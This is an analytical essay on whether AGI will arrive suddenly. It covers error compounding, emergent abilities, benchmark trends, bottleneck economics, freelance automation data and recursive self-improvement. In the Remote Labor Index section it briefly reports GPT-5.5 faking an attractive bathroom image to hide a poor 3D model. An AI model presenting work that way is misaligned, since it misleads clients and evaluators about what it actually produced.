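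Making a task longer hardly changes how far the error rate per step must fall for the chance of success to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If a machine completes each of n steps with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task is P = p^n, so −ln p = −(ln P)/n. When the error rate per step is small, it almost equals −ln p. The error rate at P = 10 per cent is therefore about ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or 22, times the rate at P = 90 per cent, whatever the value of n. A machine will master a 1,000-step task later than a 100-step task, but in both cases the transition will take about four and a half halvings of the error rate.

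The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. A machine that misunderstands one assignment in 100 from the start, and does all the others perfectly, also gets 99 per cent of steps right, but it completes 99 per cent of its tasks, not 37 per cent. If a machine instead does 99 steps perfectly and always fails the same hard one, it never finishes a task. METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 also don't fit a constant risk of failure per minute of work. A constant risk would make the 80 per cent horizon about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but it was about a tenth.

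If a system detects and corrects nine of every ten errors, a 99 per cent success rate per step is as good as 99.9 per cent. Better error checking could therefore greatly improve results even if the system makes just as many mistakes at each step.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language models a long but simple task, along with all the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became less accurate as the task went on, and they made more errors when their earlier errors were in the text they were working from. Larger models had the same problem, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The effect matters for tasks in which a mistake can be corrected, because the model has to recover with the mistake still in view.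 It makes no difference if a single mistake is enough to ruin the task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers debated a similar question about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They plotted published test results for several families of models against the computation used in training. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

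*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right. As in the 100-step calculation, the probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets a five-digit answer right only 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59 per cent of the time.

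"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports three tests of whether sudden gains come from how performance is measured. The first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the sudden gains became smooth. It also used larger test sets, which showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero, although small samples had missed this. The second found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. The third produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by using a harsh enough scoring rule.

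This was good evidence that a sharp curve can appear without a sharp change inside the model, but it didn't show that every sharp curve is an artefact of scoring. Wei and colleagues had already considered that explanation and thought it incomplete. It was also easier to find a smooth measure after seeing the larger models' results than it would have been to predict those results with one.

Later work made the distinction between a real jump and an artefact less clear. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random starting conditions. On some tasks, the models tended to learn the skill either well or hardly at all. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough, even though the odds of success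 had been improving all along. The difference between the models on either side of that jump would be real, and changing the scoring rule wouldn't remove it.

### When all-or-nothing scoring is fair

Even if a jump comes entirely from the scoring, it can matter in practice. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For such work, all-or-nothing scoring measures what people want, while partial credit measures progress they can't yet use. Partial credit is fairer for a translation, where a reader can understand the rest of the page despite one clumsy sentence.

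The time it takes to check the work also affects how sharp the threshold is. Suppose a bookkeeper can check a machine's work in a fifth of the time it would take her to do it, and has to do it herself if the machine gets it wrong. Ignoring the machine's price, the share of her time it saves is its success rate minus 20 percentage points. At the three success rates in the table of 100 steps, she would lose 19 per cent of her time, save 17 per cent, or save 70 per cent. She starts to use the machine when its success rate passes 20 per cent, which may look like a sudden change even though she saves almost nothing at that point and the benefit grows gradually from there. If nobody can check the work quickly, as with advice that may turn out badly years later, people may have to wait for a much higher success rate before using the machine.

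### One test and an index of many

Recent benchmark scores have risen steeply, sometimes without surprising the people who follow them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical of AI researchers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2 per cent when the survey opened. An announcement soon afterwards raised it to 24 per cent, which must have helped some of the forecasters. The median forecast was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62 per cent and the best score was 82 per cent. A large rise in a score is therefore not necessarily a jump above the earlier trend.

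Scores rose even more steeply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest test, which places a system in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The log-odds in the table are ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. They stretch the ends of the scale, where a small change in the score may require a large improvement.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
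| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

As a percentage, the best score rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months. In log-odds, it rose by about one unit a month both before and after July. Three results are too few to establish a trend, and using log-odds means treating the score as a chance of success, which is only a convenient assumption. Still, the figures are what we would expect from fairly steady progress through the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

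Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for models from different companies. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its context. The gap therefore reflects a change of harness, not progress over time. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. The higher score shows what Astra can do with good supporting software, and that such software can lift a system past a threshold without any change to the model.

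The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no comparable leap. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since September 2024. Epoch does find that the rate of improvement rose by about 90 per cent around April 2024, but this was not a one-off jump in scores.

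The index works rather like a chess rating, with benchmarks in place of some of the opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch uses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common. Epoch then rescales the results to convenient numbers, so a point has no meaning outside the index.

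The formula shows how an index can rise steadily while the score on one test jumps, even if both are accurate. If the best models gained about seven points between March and September, as the recent rate suggests, a benchmark whose log-odds rose by 5.8 over that period would have a slope of about 0.83 per point. Scores on it would go from 10 to 90 per cent while capability rose by just over five points, which would take about four months at that rate.

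The method fits capability scores without using release dates, so it doesn't smooth progress over time. If a new model did far better than its predecessors on most benchmarks, its score would jump, and Ho and colleagues report that the method can detect rapid accelerations. A leap on a single benchmark has less effect, because the score also depends on the model's other results and the fit can account for much of the leap by giving that benchmark a steep slope. This is reasonable for a measure of general capability, but the index could miss a jump in one very important ability.

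The index can understate a broad jump if most of its benchmarks are saturated. It also cannot measure abilities that none of its benchmarks cover, so its steady rise is better evidence about the kinds of problems researchers already test than about everything a person does at work.

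## What happens when the last missing ability arrives

A general index of AI capability can rise steadily for years while the best systems remain very bad at one or two things that most work requires. If AGI needs every ability, it arrives only when the last one does, and by then the others may be far above the human level. In 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described this as the argument from uneven skills. Its example is the self-driving car, which can drive alone only once it is safe enough in all circumstances. By then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common, even though the cars had been improving at this for years.

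### Twenty abilities in twenty years

Suppose AGI needs 20 abilities, and each reaches the human level at a random moment in the next 20 years, independently of the others. On average, the 20 moments divide the period into 21 equal gaps, so the kth ability to arrive should do so about 20k/21 years from now.

| Ability | Expected arrival (year) | Head start when the last one arrives (years) |
|---|---|---|
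| First | 1.0 | 18.1 |
| Tenth | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Nineteenth | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| Twentieth | 19.0 | none |

When AGI arrives, the 19 abilities that came before the last one have been improving beyond the human level for an average of nine and a half years, and the first of them for about 18. The example supports the claim that AGI will be very powerful when it arrives.

It gives much less support to the claim that AGI will be a surprise. After 15 years, people can already see about 15 of the 20 abilities. These have been arriving at about one a year, and AGI is just the arrival of the last one. The wait between the nineteenth and twentieth abilities exceeds two years only 12 per cent of the time.

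That wait is short because we assumed that everything arrives within 20 years, and nobody knows whether it will. Suppose instead that each ability still missing has the same chance of arriving every year, with an average wait of ten years, as before. On average, the last one would arrive around year 36, ten years after the nineteenth, so people would have time to get used to machines that could do everything except one thing.

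AI Impacts makes two objections to the uneven-skills argument. First, if the argument were right, a large jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare in the history of technology. Second, a machine can usually take over part of a person's work before it can do the rest. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. This isn't always possible, since a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer steers badly. AI Impacts concludes that the argument "seems successfully countered", unless it has overlooked a pattern of such jumps or there is some special reason to expect one with AGI.

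The objections count against a jump in the things people measure and care about, such as road safety, but not against the claim that AGI will be very powerful when it arrives.

### A shared missing ingredient

The 20 dates are unlikely to be independent. A bookkeeper, a nurse and a manager all have to learn on the job, so one advance in learning could complete many abilities together. If 8 of the 20 depend on that advance and it arrives in year 18, about 11 of the other 12 would already be in place, and the total would go from 11 to 19 at once. Somebody counting a year earlier would have found little more than half of the abilities in place.

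How suddenly AGI arrives depends largely on how many separate obstacles remain. If there are only one or two, removing them could bring most of the missing abilities, but if each solved problem exposes another, the last stage will be drawn out. Nobody has a reliable list of what is missing, so it is hard to tell which view is right.

Even a shared ingredient could arrive gradually, and the eight abilities would then improve together over time. An assistant might at first remember a client's preferences for a day, then for a month, and later learn to tell which still apply.

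### The last one per cent of the work

Bottlenecks give the last ability an economic importance that a count of abilities hides. Take a project that needs 100 hours of work, all of it necessary. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, people still need 100(1 − s) hours for the rest, so the project gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

| Share done by AI | Hours left for people | Speed-up |
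|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

Raising the automated share of work from 90 to 99 per cent matters as much, in proportion, as raising it from zero to 90, because each step cuts the remaining human work tenfold. Only full automation removes the limit that human work imposes, though the machines' work and physical processes such as concrete setting still take time.

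If each of the 20 abilities covers 5 per cent of the work, the speed-up is about 2 times in year 10, 4 times in year 15, 10 times in year 18 and 20 times in year 19. On a graph, the speed-up rises steeply at the end, but people would notice it before the last ability arrived, because workers would already be ten times as productive by year 18. The final step would come as a shock only if the earlier gains were hard to see, perhaps because firms were slow to use the new abilities.

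The last step is so valuable that companies also have a reason to pay for it early. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that fires at 500 metres a second. If it were a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to produce it. The speed of guns might jump, but their price would rise too, so value for money would jump less. By the same reasoning, the first system with the last missing ability may be very expensive to run. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

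### Weak links in the economy

Economists build similar bottlenecks into models of the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks and attribute around half of past American growth to machines taking tasks over, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In the slides for a January 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti state that they assume newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

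Their tasks are "weak links", which they express through the elasticity of substitution, σ. This number measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as the speed-up formula assumes. When σ is between 0 and 1, firms can lean towards whatever is abundant, but an unlimited supply of one task still can't replace another. In a simple version of such a model, with equally important tasks and workers who move freely to the tasks that remain, doing a share s instantly multiplies output by

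(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, automating 90 per cent of tasks multiplies output by 100 rather than 10. So weak links alone don't imply that AI will have little effect on output before the last task is automated.

Jones and Tonetti project far smaller gains because machines in their model don't do tasks instantly. If machine productivity grows three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, it takes about 23 years to double relative to that of workers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement of computer chips, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's critical blog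 post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than the paper allows. Jones and Tonetti mark their numbers as preliminary, and their results depend heavily on the assumed speed of AI.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts very rapid progress in capabilities but questions how soon it will raise economic growth.

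Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. Breaking one link can damage the whole chain, so a criminal with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm to the financial system. The public's shock might then come from an AI with uneven abilities, years before anything qualified as AGI.

### Wages before the end

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages on the way to full automation. Tasks in their model differ in how hard they are to automate. Automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive, but at higher levels it lowers them by displacing workers. Investment pushes wages up, since more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek's overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.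 Wages can fall if automation goes too fast, even in an economy that never fully automates.

The two AGI scenarios assume that there is a hardest task, so machines can eventually do them all. Korinek and Suh assume that this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in the other, a range they took from a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the baseline scenario, wages grow for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so many workers would feel the shock before the last ability arrived. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably but would reduce output by a growing fraction.

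The outcome changes without the assumption that there is a hardest task and that machines can reach it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. Depending on conditions, the economy either never automates fully or does so slowly, with the share of tasks left to people falling as a power law in time. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it would take ten times as long to reach 1 per cent as to reach 10 per cent. Growth can still become explosive in this model when capital accumulates, so a long tail of human tasks rules out a clear final day but not dramatic change.

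### The worker who does what is left

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies the bottleneck inside a single job. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the quality of each task together, so one badly done task spoils the product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one of her tasks, she can spend the freed time on her remaining tasks.

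For example, a worker might have ten hours to split between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the product is the two qualities multiplied together.

| Quality of the machine's work | Worker does both | One task each | Machine does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 9 |
| 6 | 25 | 60 | 36 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 81 |
| 12 | 25 | 120 | 144 |

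The machine is worth using once its quality passes 2.5, half the worker's own quality when she did both tasks. At quality 6 it does both tasks better than she did then, but dropping her would cut the value from 60 to 36, because she now gives one task her full attention. The product is better without her only once the machine's quality passes 10. Her contribution shrinks to nothing as the machine approaches that point, so the value doesn't jump when the machine takes over her last task. The unlimited speed-up at 100 per cent automation came from assuming that AI works instantly. If the machine is good but not instant, the transition to full automation can be smooth.

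Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise while automation is partial, and that measures which add up the risk to each task separately overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, so it can automate in sudden jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. A jump in one firm would not mean a sudden change worldwide, however, unless many firms faced the same bottleneck.

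### Work that changes shape

The bottleneck formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but customers and firms can change the list. A shopkeeper who once hired a designer for a logo, a brochure and a website might now generate the logo with AI, drop the brochure and keep the designer for the website. AI then produces value even though it couldn't have done the original job.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. Firms bundle steps into tasks and jobs by weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination. Giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it may not be worthwhile. A person might do one middle step better than the AI, but handing the work over and back could cost more than her skill is worth. The model implies that an improvement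 in AI quality can have a disproportionate effect, so reorganising work doesn't guarantee a smooth path. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that smooth technological change mostly shifts the content of jobs smoothly, while standardised interfaces or a change in the number of jobs produce abrupt reorganisation.

Some of this is happening in freelance work. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the freelance marketplace Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In a third-party count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with writing down 32 per cent and translation down 20 per cent. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. But contracts for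 generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in the first quarter, though average income per contract fell by 13 per cent.

AI may not explain all of the decline, but if it takes over work in pieces, we would expect small, simple jobs to suffer first. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients combine tasks in new ways around AI, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies gain from that conclusion, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the view that people reorganise work long before AI can do all of it.

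### Whole projects done by AI

Benchmarks of paid work let us compare how well AI does parts of a job with how well it does the whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests whether an AI can complete freelance projects from beginning to end. Its 240 projects include product designs, animated videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

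| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In the latest ranking, dated 10 November and reported in Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came second, completing 21.3 per cent of freelance projects, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 per cent. Astra shows how uneven a model's skills can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet it completes only about one freelance project in five.

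Many failures look like bottlenecks. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 35.7 per cent of early failures to incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stop too soon, and 14.8 per cent to inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views. Poor quality was the most common problem, at 45.6 per cent. A project could fail in more than one way. Successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and finding data.

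The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in the July results, AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. AI systems finished some digital art and coding work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. This suggests that particular missing abilities hold them back more than the amount of work does.

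Checking is one of them. An automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen how bad the model was. As long as AI judges such work poorly, a person has to check it, which limits the speed-up.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from the test's set-up rather than the models. The early systems could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second AI that criticised its work until it improved. That budget is close to the $200 price of the median project, so an AI that does the work well won't necessarily do it much more cheaply yet.

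The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent within four months of November, but no percentage can keep doubling, and the remaining projects may well be the hardest. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can do all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that need conversations with clients or months of waiting for results.

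Models do better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark, because it tests narrower tasks that many professions share. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were already near human parity on these tasks, when the best models completed 2.5 per cent of whole projects. A later version, GDPval-AA v2, ranks models against one another on the Elo scale. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points above Fable 5. By the Elo formula, that lead means Opus 5 wins at least 64 per cent of comparisons between the two, but the ratings don't measure how either model compares with a professional.

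The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supports both sides. AI can be very valuable on single tasks while failing at most whole projects, but it could become able to complete many of those projects in quick succession once its weak abilities improve. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* discussed the two benchmarks alongside a theory that automation will come later but faster than expected. When the brief was published, the best systems completed only about 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

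A similar gap appears within one test. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* sets 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent of them but scores 77.4 per cent on average, which suggests it gets a good deal right on the tasks it doesn't pass.

A job involves more than completing individual projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not show that AI could take over a profession. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index.

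Fable 5.1 completed 17.9 per cent of the freelance projects and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent, which is the best sign so far of many abilities arriving together. One shared improvement could have made the model better at many kinds of project, or several smaller improvements could have made many nearly acceptable projects acceptable. A breakdown by type of project would help to tell which happened. If completion rates rose in music, architecture and animation together, a shared improvement would be more plausible, whereas gains only in writing and images would look more like a few more abilities arriving separately.

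## Whether capability itself could jump

A jump in capability would be a rise above trend across many kinds of task at once. Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, but that index covers only freelance projects, so it can't show whether the model's general ability rose above trend.

People who expect a jump usually connect it with a fast takeoff from the human level to far beyond it. In Nick Bostrom's classification, which AI Impacts treats as common usage, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A fast takeoff could follow a long, gradual approach to the human level, so it would not by itself make the arrival of AGI sudden. It would do so only if whatever drives the takeoff began before AI reached the human level. The most likely driver is AI research done by machines, since a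 machine could be very good at improving AI while still poor at nursing or selling houses.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. Progress could therefore slow down even if AI research were completely automated.

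The outcome depends on one number. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Let φ be the percentage by which the rate of improvement in A rises when A itself rises by 1 per cent, while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. In the simplest model,

φ = s + r × c.

Here s is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, c is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and r is how strongly the rate of discovery responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if φ is greater than 1. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where the product doesn't do the research, the equivalent of φ is well below 1.

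If φ stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes eight months.

| φ | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |

A self-sustaining loop needn't be abrupt. With φ at 1.2, the doubling time for efficiency takes two and a half years to fall from eight months to four, and another fifteen months to fall to two. Anyone who could measure it would have years of warning. Efficiency would in theory become infinite after about five years, though nothing real does that. The loop is much more sudden if φ is far above 1 or if the first doubling is already quick.

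Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough today by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year, and they use the index to estimate how much capability rises with training computation. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

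The 15 per cent threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. If everything else stays the same, the threshold changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress used, and published estimates differ widely.

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The highest estimate, from Epoch AI's Anson Ho, would reverse the verdict, because 9 per cent is more than 7. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that extra effort is producing only the same progress, the threshold rises again. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the newest models probably added more per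 point than the early ones did. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, so it supports little more than "not yet, on the central estimate".

### What AI contributes to research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's work changed. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

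Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, however, and the more direct evidence is weaker. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with the 26 per cent figure because, by the bottleneck formula, doing that share of the work instantly makes a project only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude presumably helps with some of the rest.

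METR tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. That amount would pay for about four percentage points of human progress, but the agents made only small contributions. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, because most of the people's time went into ideas that didn't work, and that time is hard to price.

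*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that work on AI R&D to a robot that helps pick apples and has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, each new model will bring a burst of easy improvements, followed by a slower period in which people have to find the harder ones.

Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" that come from AI's uneven abilities. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to zero, total efficiency only doubles, and the spurt ends. Better algorithms may also need more computation to be useful. In the extreme case, they help only if the developer has enough chips to use them, so a burst of discoveries would produce little until new data centres opened.

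Even a strong loop might not lead to AGI. AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a management decision was wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked abilities than in broad ones. AI might improve rapidly at mathematics and software while improving at the old pace in other work. They add that a narrow system might discover, for example, a much more efficient way to learn on the job, and the acceleration could then spread to other abilities.

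### How long a takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project models takeoff as a series of milestones, starting with the automated coder. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The crucial question is whether AI's taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, which is roughly whether φ is greater than 1. *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's later model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and takeoff lasts months in some and many years in others. The short takeoffs result from the assumed feedback, so they aren't evidence for it.

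AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the same feedback, asking them to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In the 2023 round, slightly over half of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. But the typical respondent doesn't expect this to happen immediately. In the 2022 round, the median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. The median estimate that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was only 10 per cent.

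In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance of an earlier and more measurable acceleration, in which effective computation, which combines chips with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028, though that successor might be only slightly better.

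The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of his series on AI and compute. He argues partly that recent gains came from increases in compute that developers can't repeat cheaply. They have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If this uses 1 per cent of a training budget, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total. Another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Faster progress during the cheap stage could then look like the start of an explosion when it was actually close to slowing down. AI that discovers more efficient training methods could weaken this argument, so Ord's prediction partly depends on how much AI speeds up its own development.

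### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a jump for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a much more powerful kind of AI will emerge suddenly into an unprepared world. He doesn't think large language models will become superintelligent. They are already useful because they imitate the enormous amount people have written, but he thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. He cites the human brain as proof that this core exists, since people can build rockets and found companies although evolution never prepared them for either, and they learn to do so without training on most of the internet.

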